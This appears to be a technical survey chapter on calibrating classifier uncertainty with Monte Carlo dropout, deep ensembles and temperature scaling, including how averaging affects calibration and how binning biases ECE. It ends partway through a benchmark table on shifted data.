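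Gal and Ghahramani use a family of distributions in which each draw is one fitted set of weights with random columns set to zero. They show that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered statistical model of unknown functions. The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer. Each dropout mask then gives a draw from an approximate posterior, and averaging the outputs of S passes estimates the Bayesian prediction. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that such a network could pass uncertain inputs to a person, for example when sorting letters by zip code.

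They illustrated the idea with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii. Far beyond the dates in the training data, an ordinary run of the network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With dropout left on, the prediction was no better, but its spread was wide. But the width depended heavily on the network's design. With a different activation function, the spread was so narrow that the plot shows eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

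### Why the spread need not shrink

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper that the dropout spread follows the dropout rate and need not shrink with more data. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct and extend the analysis. Their simplest network has K weights, and its output is the sum of those that the mask leaves on. Dropout pushes all the weights towards a common value w, so the output has mean K(1 − r)w and variance K·r(1 − r)w². Training on targets with average ȳ gives

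w = ȳ / (K(1 − r) + r), and therefore variance = K·r(1 − r)·ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)².

The formula includes neither the number of training cases nor the noise in them. Verdoja and Kyrki tested it with 500 weights and 3,200 targets that averaged 10. The targets had a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. By ordinary statistics, the variance of the estimated average is 0.0003 for the first and 0.03 for the second, a hundredfold difference. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050 for both, and the trained networks had variances of 0.058 and 0.076. Raising the rate to 0.5 increased the networks' variances to 0.214 and 0.249. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same dependence on the rate in a small network with several layers.

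Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for any network architecture. Duplicating every case in the training set leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread stay the same too. They call the result "somewhat contrived". It also keeps the penalty on the weights fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation reduces weight decay as the dataset grows. That would change the weights somewhat, but the masks still produce a spread as long as the dropout rate is fixed and the weights are not zero. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an example in which a learning agent's dropout uncertainty did not reliably fall over 10,000 training episodes and sometimes rose, while methods that trained on resampled data became steadily more certain.

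For a gate, a spread that is too wide everywhere is a fairly mild problem. If it were twice as large on every input, the ranking of cases would not change, and a threshold set from labelled cases would account for the difference. It is worse if the spread is too wide on some inputs and too narrow on others. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network fitted by sampling both became less certain inside the gap, but the dropout spread stayed nearly constant across the whole range.

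Their networks for this test had only two hidden layers of 32 units, while Gal and Ghahramani's example used four or five layers of 1,024. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, advises that larger models give better uncertainty estimates. But the spread was just as flat in a two-dimensional test with layers of 124 units and 10,000 training points. In an appendix to *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), the spread instead fell almost to zero wherever there were data. The pattern evidently depends on the network and the task, so an operator has to check it on the model in use.

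Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the form of the dropout distribution. With P weights that are each either on or off, dropout can produce at most 2^P different models, or 1,024 in their example of a curve with ten weights. None of these is the true model, so the dropout distribution assigns it zero probability. The positions of the models are also an artefact, since each model is made by setting some weights in the same fitted set to zero. Dropout therefore always yields many separate peaks, even if the true posterior has only one.

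The zero probability matters less for a gate than the point about positions. Any finite collection of models almost certainly misses the exact truth, and a gate needs only predictions that are good enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. But if the passes are all cut-down versions of one solution, they may share its mistakes, and agreement between them is weak evidence that the answer is right. Le Folgoc and colleagues propose reading dropout as a change to the prior that favours networks with many zero weights, and *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) develops a similar reading. On either account dropout can still be useful, but its spread is no longer automatically the posterior uncertainty of the original model.

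### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

Defenders of the Bayesian reading accept that a fixed dropout rate is a problem. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) call it a degeneracy in *Concrete Dropout*, because a model can then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They argue that the rate should adapt to the data and approach zero as the amount of data grows without limit. *Deep Insights* proves the claim about unlimited data for linear regression.

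The simplest way to choose the dropout rate is to train networks at several rates and keep the network whose averaged predictions give held-out cases the highest likelihood. Many users instead choose the rate for accuracy, but the most accurate rate may not produce the most informative spread. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and uses 12.5%.

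Concrete Dropout learns a dropout rate for each layer during training. Gradient descent can't adjust the rate through an on–off mask, because a tiny change in the rate usually leaves the mask unchanged. The method therefore replaces the mask's zeros and ones with random values between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends, which vary smoothly with the rate. It also adds a term to the loss that pulls the rate towards 0.5. This pull is stronger in larger layers and weaker with more data, so the learned rate depends on the size of the dataset and the duplication result no longer applies.

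Gal and colleagues tested Concrete Dropout on points from a straight line with added noise. The learned dropout rates fell from close to 0.5 in every layer with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread narrowed. Both should shrink as data grows, but the rates were still far from zero even though 10,000 points determine a straight line almost perfectly. On images of road scenes, Concrete Dropout improved calibration over hand-tuned dropout, while the segmentation quality score rose only from 67.2 to 67.4.

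Osband and colleagues reply that the method improves the approximation as data accumulate, but with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference. *Deep Insights* reports mixed results from optimising the rate. Under one assumed noise level, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the training objective than no dropout but gave worse predictions on test data. A better rate also does not ensure that the spread grows where data are scarce, because the learned rates apply to every input alike and differences between inputs still have to come from the weights.

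### Where the dropout layers are

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires dropout before every weight layer, but many networks have it in only a few places. All layers before the first mask produce the same output in every pass. If they map an input from a new class to the same features as a familiar input, the later layers produce the same output for both under any given mask, so neither the average nor the spread can distinguish them. This limitation is most severe when dropout is applied only before the last layer to save running time.

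In Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for the last layer, the variance also grows with ȳ², so large outputs have a large spread regardless of how well the model has learned that kind of input. They found the effect strongest with dropout just before the final layer, and suggest using dropout only in the inner layers if outputs vary widely. A constant added to the output can also remove the spread. When they trained a network on noisy data with the same average everywhere, its weights went to zero and the constant, which dropout doesn't affect, came to equal the average.

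Nguyen and colleagues found a related effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. The distance between the classifier's last-layer outputs on different passes mostly followed the size of the logits, and was smaller for images from a different dataset than for digits. When they compared only the directions of the outputs, the unfamiliar images had the larger spread, as they should.

There is no agreed best placement for dropout layers. In Gal and colleagues' digit classifier, the learned dropout rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the dataset grew. In their road-scene network, the rates were highest in the second and last layers and near zero in the middle layers, though an earlier manual search on a similar task had found that dropout worked best in the middle layers. The safest course is to choose the placement, like the rate, by comparing risk–coverage curves on held-out cases.

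### Networks trained without dropout

Software can add dropout masks to a network that was trained without them, but the Bayesian derivation doesn't cover this use. The spread then depends on how the network distributes its evidence across units. Suppose one network gets a logit gap of 4 from a single unit, and another gets it from 100 units that contribute 0.04 each. Without dropout, both have a confidence of 0.982. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the first network loses its only evidence in a fifth of the passes. Its gap is 0 in those passes and 5 in the rest, so its average confidence drops to 0.895. The second network's gap stays at 4, give or take 0.2, and its average confidence hardly changes. Training with dropout favours the second arrangement. The first network's larger spread reflects its dependence on one unit, and doesn't necessarily mean it has less information about the case.

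Djupskås and colleagues got a more Bayesian-looking spread from networks trained without dropout than from networks trained with it. But they combined several networks trained from different random starting points, and they attribute the improved shape to variation between those networks. Their result is therefore not evidence that adding dropout masks to a single trained network works.

### Calibrating the averaged output

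Averaging lowers confidence only where the passes disagree. If every pass gives 0.95 to cases that the network gets right 85% of the time, the average is 0.95 too. *Bayesian Neural Networks* describes a galaxy classifier whose calibration with Monte Carlo dropout was "much improved, but not perfect". The averaged output may need a temperature of its own, and Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) apply one inside each pass:

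p̄_k(T) = (1/S) · Σ_s softmax_k(z^(s) / T)

Here z^(s) is the list of logits from pass s. They fit T to the averaged prediction, but otherwise in the usual way, on 5,000 held-out images. Their tests used 25 passes and a Gaussian approximation to the usual on–off noise. They measured calibration error as an ECE computed class by class and then averaged. On CIFAR-100, scaling reduced this error from 20.5% to 10.8% for one network and from 32.4% to 12.9% for another. That is a large improvement, but the remaining error would still matter for a gate whose threshold is calculated from costs.

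Dividing each pass's logits by the temperature T before averaging can change how cases rank by confidence even with two classes, which cannot happen with a single network. If case A has a logit gap of 2 in every pass, its confidence is 0.881. If case B has a gap of 6 in half the passes and 1 in the other half, its average confidence is 0.864. At T = 2, A falls to 0.731 and B to 0.788, so B now ranks above A. An anonymous reviewer, whose comments Laves and colleagues print with their paper, pointed out that one could rescale the averaged prediction instead. With two classes, that would preserve the order.

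Scaling inside the passes also changes the mutual information. In the earlier example of passes at 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 moves them to 0.75 and 0.25. The average is still 0.5, but the mutual information falls from 0.368 to 0.131, so any threshold on disagreement has to be set again after calibration.

Laves and colleagues also try to calibrate entropy. They normalise it by dividing by its maximum, log K for K classes, and aim for cases with a value of 0.2 to be wrong 20% of the time. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, scaling lowered the ordinary calibration error of both networks but raised the entropy-based error, from 2.1% to 3.5% for one and from 2.5% to 5.1% for the other. They attribute this to the networks being well calibrated already. A more basic reason is that normalised entropy isn't an error rate. A two-class model that gives a confidence of 0.90 and is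 right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its normalised entropy is 0.47 and its error rate is 0.10. An operator who wants a threshold that corresponds to an error rate should calibrate the averaged top-class confidence, and should use labelled cases to set any threshold on entropy.

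## How deep ensembles work and when averaging harms calibration

The passes in Monte Carlo dropout are all versions of one trained network and may share its mistakes. A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks instead. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it as a source of confidence scores in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Their recipe has four steps:

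1. Give M networks of the same design different random starting weights.
2. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order.
3. Run each new input through all M networks and apply the softmax to each output.
4. Average the M lists of probabilities and predict the class with the largest average.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends an ensemble of M = 5 networks. The formulas for predictive entropy and mutual information carry over from Monte Carlo dropout, with networks in place of passes. Adversarial training, an optional step, adds copies of the training cases with small changes chosen to raise the loss. It helped with handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

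Many older ensemble methods trained each member on its own random resample of the data to make the members differ. For neural networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and deep networks perform worse when trained on less data.

On ImageNet, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.96 to 0.81. Five more networks reduced these only to 18.7% and 0.79. On digits and house numbers, ensembles beat Monte Carlo dropout when dropout used as many passes as the ensemble had networks. In a test that mixed digits with images of letters, the dropout classifier was often wrong when its confidence was high, while the ensemble made such errors much less often.

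These early results did not settle whether ensembles are well calibrated. The classification experiments measured accuracy, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, and the last two can improve when accuracy improves, even if calibration does not. The experiments also did not compare ensembles with temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues were developing at about the same time.

### Why the members disagree

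Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss step by step, and many different sets of weights give a large network a low loss. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found that two networks trained from different starts had almost unrelated weights and similar accuracy but disagreed on many individual images. Snapshots from a single training run agreed far more. The random start contributed more to the disagreement between networks than the random order of the data did.

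They then generated variants of a single trained network in four ways, including dropout at various rates. The variants' predictions stayed close to those of the original network, and variants that disagreed with it more were less accurate. Independently trained networks disagreed more than the variants and were more accurate. The difference was larger on harder tasks and with stronger networks.

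Independent networks also disagreed more on inputs from new classes than snapshots or random variations of a single run did. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions (also called mutual information) was 0.384 for independent networks and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the others. More disagreement lowers the average confidence, so a gate is more likely to refer such inputs.

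Members still share their design and training data, so they can also share mistakes. If a hospital's records consistently mislabel one disease, all five networks will probably learn the wrong label and agree on it. The amount of disagreement also depends on the task. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of five networks that classify data arranged as graphs. These ensembles gave the right labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, and their ECE was sometimes worse. On classic image benchmarks, the gain in likelihood was roughly 20%. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that ensembles whose members share most of their weights to save computing resources can also behave much like one network.

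### Why averaging lowers confidence

Write p_k^(m) for the probability that member m gives to class k, and let w be the class with the largest average. The ensemble's confidence is then

p̄_w = (1/M) · Σ_m p_w^(m) ≤ (1/M) · Σ_m max_k p_k^(m).

The inequality holds because no member can give class w a higher probability than it gives its own top class. The ensemble's confidence therefore never exceeds the average confidence of its members.

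Suppose three members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The ensemble predicts the first class with 0.7 confidence. The third member predicts the second class with 0.7 confidence, so the members' own confidences average 0.833. If the third member had given the first class 0.6, both figures would be 0.8. Averaging therefore lowers top-class confidence below the members' average only when the members disagree about the answer.

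Meanwhile, the ensemble usually gets more answers right than its average member. Let A and C be the members' average accuracy and confidence, and A_e and C_e those of the ensemble. Since C_e ≤ C,

A_e − C_e ≥ (A_e − A) + (A − C).

If the members are overconfident, A − C is negative, and the ensemble's gain in accuracy offsets some or all of that gap. If the members' confidence matches their accuracy, A − C is zero, and the ensemble is underconfident by at least its gain in accuracy. Wu and Gales (2021) prove an equivalent result in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*. They show that if confidence matches accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member.

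Averaging can improve the Brier score even when it makes calibration worse. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the variance of their predictions. In the example, if the first class is right, the members' Brier scores (summed over both classes) are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.34. The ensemble scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.16 is the variance. The improvement is the same if the second class is right.

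### Experiments with calibrated members

Rahaman and Thiery (2021) demonstrate this effect in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and compared averages of scaled and unscaled members:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
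| Average of unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average of unscaled networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The unscaled networks were overconfident, and averaging reduced their ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. Early studies usually averaged unscaled networks, which helps to explain why ensembles have a reputation for good calibration. Averaging probably overcorrected even here and left the ensemble underconfident, since the best temperature for the ensemble was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments.

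Averaging calibrated networks raised ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. The gain in accuracy accounts for 7.6 percentage points of the ensemble's underconfidence, and most of the rest must come from the drop in confidence. The negative log-likelihood and Brier score still improved, and the variance identity guarantees the improvement in Brier score.

Averaging can also harm calibration when networks have no fitted temperatures. Training on blended images with Mixup tends to make networks underconfident, and averaging then increases the calibration error. Rahaman and Thiery trained such networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added noise. ECE was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for their average and 1.7% for the average with its own fitted temperature. Monte Carlo dropout showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 4.9% for individual models and 9.1% for the average.

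Suppose a gate has a cost ratio of 20 to 1 and a threshold of 0.95, and answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right 97% of the time. Automating one of these cases has an expected cost of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, but the gate sends it to review, which costs 1. The loss of 0.4 per case is smaller than the 2 per case in the earlier example of an overconfident gate, but the extra reviews can still take up a lot of reviewers' time.

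### Calibrating before or after averaging

The obvious remedy is to calibrate the ensemble as a whole. One way is to scale every member with one shared temperature, fitted to the averaged prediction, as Laves and colleagues do with dropout passes. The members themselves then end up slightly overconfident, which compensates for the effect of averaging. The other way, which Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate, averages first and then rescales the averaged probabilities:

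p_k(T) = p̄_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p̄_j^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, for example, an average of 0.7 in a two-class problem becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. In Rahaman and Thiery's tests, both methods worked about equally well, and both worked better than calibrating each member separately. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) reached the same conclusion in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*.

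Wu and Gales tested ensembles of four network designs on CIFAR-100, choosing temperatures to minimise the ensemble's ECE on 5,000 held-out images. For LeNet, a small older design, ECE fell from 11.6% without scaling to 3.2% with scaling before averaging and 2.2% with scaling afterwards. For a wide residual network, it fell from 3.2% to 1.9% and 1.8%. For an ensemble of 121-layer networks, it stayed at 1.6% with either method. For a 100-layer network, choosing the temperature by ECE and scaling after averaging lowered ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but worsened the negative log-likelihood from 0.670 to 0.685.

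They also tried six temperatures, one for each range of the ensemble's confidence, which often lowered ECE further. Using this scheme in a gate needs care, because different temperatures can reverse the confidence ranking of two cases on either side of a boundary.

As with dropout passes, scaling before averaging can change the order of the cases even with two classes. It can also change the predicted class, which scaling after averaging never does.

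*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) examines ensembles outside image classification, in forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It reports that the ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all of their members, although both were fairly well calibrated. At short range, the ensembles also had worse negative log-likelihoods and Brier scores than expected, and temperature scaling corrected this.

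Calibrating an ensemble requires labelled cases that none of its members trained on. Some operators hold out a different part of the data for each member, which makes the members more varied but leaves no common set for calibration. As a compromise, Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose held-out sets that partly overlap.

The right temperature can also differ between populations. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), an ensemble of calibrated members needed a temperature below 1 on its own kind of data and above 1 on texts from an outside source. An operator who sharpens the ensemble to suit familiar cases may make it more overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Rahaman and Thiery found the opposite pattern on noisy images, so operators can't safely assume either direction.

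### Scaling noise and disagreement separately

A single temperature cannot correct an ensemble that overstates noise and understates disagreement. How much the members disagree depends on training choices such as weight decay, batch size and learning rate, which developers rarely make with disagreement in mind. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) address this in *JUCAL*, a method that fits two numbers:

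p̄ = (1/M) · Σ_m softmax( ((1 − c_2) · z̄ + c_2 · z^(m)) / c_1 )

Here z^(m) is the list of logits from member m, and z̄ is the average of these lists. The number c_1 acts as a temperature on every member. Values of c_2 above 1 move the members' logits away from their average, and values below 1 move them towards it. Setting both c_1 and c_2 to 1 gives the ordinary ensemble. A grid search finds the pair that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out cases.

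Two cases from a two-class ensemble with two members show what the second number adds:

| Case | Logit gaps of the two members | Plain average | One temperature after averaging, T = 0.5 | JUCAL, c_1 = 0.5 and c_2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| B | 4 and 0 | 0.741 | 0.891 | 0.509 |

Pool-then-calibrate, which uses one temperature, raises both confidences and leaves B's slightly higher. JUCAL raises the confidence for A, where the members agree, and lowers it for B, where they don't. A gate with a threshold of 0.85 would accept both cases with pool-then-calibrate but only A with JUCAL. This is an improvement only if disagreement predicts errors, which is why JUCAL fits c_2 to labelled cases.

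Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on full and one-tenth-size versions of six text-classification datasets. The ensemble members were language models fine-tuned in an earlier project. JUCAL lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. On most datasets it also lowered the average error over all rejection rates, a measure that matters more for a gate. Pool-then-calibrate had no effect on that measure. Five members with JUCAL did better than 50 with a single temperature on most datasets.

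A measure of missing knowledge should shrink as data grows, and JUCAL's estimate of disagreement also did this more consistently than the dropout spread often does. With ensembles of 50, the estimate was smaller with the full data than with a tenth of it on all six datasets, and with ensembles of five, on five of the six. The estimate of noise showed no consistent trend.

These ensembles mixed models of different designs and sizes, selected for how well they worked together, so five copies of one design may benefit less. Heiss and colleagues note that they used rather large calibration sets. JUCAL can only amplify existing disagreement, so c_2 has no effect if all the members give the same logits to a patient with an unknown disease.

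### Whether one larger network would do as well

Training and running five networks takes a lot of computation, and Abe and colleagues argue that using it for one larger network could bring the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with a single wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the usual test images and 0.210 on a newer set collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for much the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the usual images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as between two ensembles of equal quality.

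Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among ensemble members warns of unfamiliar inputs. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But among images on which members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same for both groups. Any difference was at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. The members' own uncertainty therefore already provided most of the warning.

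They also plotted performance on familiar images against performance on shifted ones, using 137 single models for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Ensembles followed the same trend as single models in accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score. Their calibration on shifted images was no better than that of single models with similar calibration on familiar ones. An ensemble that outperforms its members on shifted images may do so simply because it is a better classifier.

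This evidence is strong for shifted inputs, but all the shifted datasets contain the same classes as the training data. It does not show that disagreement is redundant for inputs from novel classes, where Fort and colleagues found large differences between independent networks and variations of one network. But Fort and colleagues did not control for the members' own uncertainty, so their comparison doesn't refute Abe and colleagues. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, cites Abe and colleagues as a caution against treating ensembles as the gold standard.

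JUCAL, however, provides some evidence that disagreement between ensemble members adds information beyond their average uncertainty. Giving disagreement a separate weight improved case selection on most datasets. But Heiss and colleagues did not compare their ensembles with a larger single model of equal accuracy, so the improvement doesn't show that a gate needs an ensemble.

Abe and colleagues recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve an existing design, because it isn't always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble. An operator who could use either should fit a separate temperature for each and compare their risk–coverage curves on the same labelled cases, since equal Brier scores don't guarantee equal selective risk at the coverage the operator needs.

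## Calibration benchmarks on familiar and shifted data

The first benchmark of temperature scaling appeared together with the method. For networks trained on six collections of photographs and three of text, Guo and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after scaling. They fitted each temperature on a validation set and measured ECE on a separate test set, using 15 bins of equal width. Training, validation and test cases all came from the same source, so the results describe familiar data only. In this selection, the number in a network's name gives its depth in layers:

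| Data | Network | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| Birds (200 species) | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-152 | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| 20 Newsgroups | DAN-3 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters news | DAN-3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Most networks started with an ECE between 4% and 10%, and temperature scaling brought every image network below 2.4%. Scaling worked less well on text, halving the ECE on 20 Newsgroups and slightly raising it on Reuters. Guo and colleagues suggest that the data split or the choice of bins may explain the Reuters result. They also point out that the Reuters and house-number networks made very few mistakes (3% and 2%), which leaves little room for a large ECE. For the house numbers, an ECE of 0.44% is still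 more than a fifth of the error rate.

### Newer architectures

These networks are now outdated, and the conclusion people drew from them, that more accurate networks are worse calibrated, no longer fully holds. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families, fitting temperatures on a fifth of ImageNet's validation images and testing on the rest. The two families that stood out, Vision Transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, the sliding filters of older networks. Both were highly accurate and well calibrated before any scaling, and they remained better calibrated than older families after it.

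Within most model families, the larger models had a slightly higher ECE on familiar images but made fewer errors. On distorted images, the larger models were usually better calibrated. The amount of pretraining (earlier training on a big general collection) had little effect. For one residual network, raising the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture makes much of the difference, but they don't isolate the cause.

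They also compared two sizes of the same residual design to examine the choice between an accurate model and a well-calibrated one. The larger model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and an ECE 0.9 points higher. When they penalized both errors and referrals, the larger model had the lower total penalty at every penalty ratio they tried, as long as the gate referred no more than 70% of cases. Operators should therefore hesitate to choose a less accurate model for its lower ECE, since temperature scaling often corrects most of the calibration error on familiar data and no equally simple step corrects wrong predictions.

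### Networks that start out underconfident

Some recent networks are underconfident on familiar data. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports this for two networks that classify brain tumours on MRI scans. Their average fitted temperature was 0.62, which raises confidence, and scaling cut ECE from 0.066 to 0.020 for one network and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the other. The paper's figures do not support its claim that averaging over dropout passes also restores calibration. Averaging over 20 passes gave ECEs of 0.070 and 0.074, slightly worse than a single ordinary run. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the passes disagree on the answer, so it would be expected to make underconfidence worse.

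Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles can be much worse calibrated than a plain network. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition*, a study of hand gestures recognised from muscle signals, reports an ECE of 0.024 for a plain network, 0.163 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.133 for a deep ensemble. The last two methods average several predictions, and both were underconfident. The three methods had almost the same negative log-likelihood (1.053, 1.046 and 1.051) and the same Brier score (0.112). Since the averaged predictions scored as well despite poorer calibration, they probably contained slightly more information about the right answer. A temperature below 1 might have corrected their underconfidence and improved their scores.

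*Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) also reports one measure worsening while another improved. On 600 test images, averaging 20 dropout passes instead of using one worsened ECE from 0.090 to 0.139 but improved the Brier score from 0.0454 to 0.0427. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.7%.

Ensembles can still improve classification accuracy. In the benchmark for the software library *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), ensembling three Vision Transformers raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2%, and temperature scaling then improved the ensemble's calibration further.

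### How binning and small test sets distort ECE

The measured ECE is an estimate, and Minderer and colleagues describe two biases in it. Errors that cancel within a bin make it too low, while small samples make it too high because chance moves the accuracy in each bin away from the mean confidence, and ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps.

The second effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right on a share a of the cases in every bin, and N test cases fall evenly into B bins. By the normal approximation, its expected ECE is about

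0.8 · √(a(1 − a) · B / N),

although the true value is zero. For a = 0.85 this gives:

| Test cases | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| 40,000 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

Real scores usually bunch near 1, where accuracy is high, and leave most bins nearly empty, so the noise tends to be smaller than this, but it's still large enough to undermine many small studies. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* has a test set of 150 cases, for which the formula gives 0.09 with 15 bins. It reports that dropout averaging raised ECE from 0.050 to 0.076, while the negative log-likelihood improved from 0.445 to 0.370 and the Brier score got slightly worse. These data can't show whether dropout helped or harmed calibration.

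In *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, each test fold had between 158 and 195 images. Temperature scaling lowered the mean ECE of a Vision Transformer from 0.094 to 0.082 but raised another network's from 0.077 to 0.085. The paper attributes the increase to fitted temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.8 in several folds, which it says amplified a mild underconfidence. But a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it should have reduced any underconfidence. Chance variation in the test folds or in the data used to fit the temperature is a better explanation. The rise of 0.06 points on Reuters, which had 2,189 test documents, also looks like noise.

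The bias also depends on accuracy, because a(1 − a) is largest at 0.5. A model that is right half the time gets more than twice the sampling noise of one that is right 95% of the time. This can distort comparisons between a strong and a weak model, or between familiar and shifted data. Minderer and colleagues found that, among versions of one residual design after scaling, whether ECE rose or fell as the error rate increased depended on the number of bins. In *Calibration in One Go* (2026), which uses a related measure based on squared gaps, increasing only the number of bins, from 10 to 500, raised the measured calibration error of one method on CIFAR-10 by about 9%.

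An operator can estimate the noise in the ECE for a test set by simulation. The simulation randomly marks each prediction right or wrong, using the model's confidence as the probability of being right, and then computes the ECE. The operator repeats this a few hundred times. If the real ECE is no larger than most of the simulated ones, the test set gives no good evidence of miscalibration. The Brier score and the log-likelihood need no bins and are also worth reporting.

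### Artificial distortions

Sampling noise is a minor concern in the best-known benchmark of shifted inputs, by Ovadia and colleagues, because the test sets are large and so are the errors it found. They trained networks on clean data and tested them on shifted data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, making 80 altered versions of each test set. They used ten members for the ensembles and 128 passes for Monte Carlo dropout, and they fitted the temperature on clean validation data, as an operator who can't foresee the shift would have to.

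They also included a task with no images, predicting whether someone would click on an advertisement. The dataset has 37 million examples from the advertising company Criteo. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the altered versions.

| Data | | Unscaled network | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
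|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advertising | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advertising | upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

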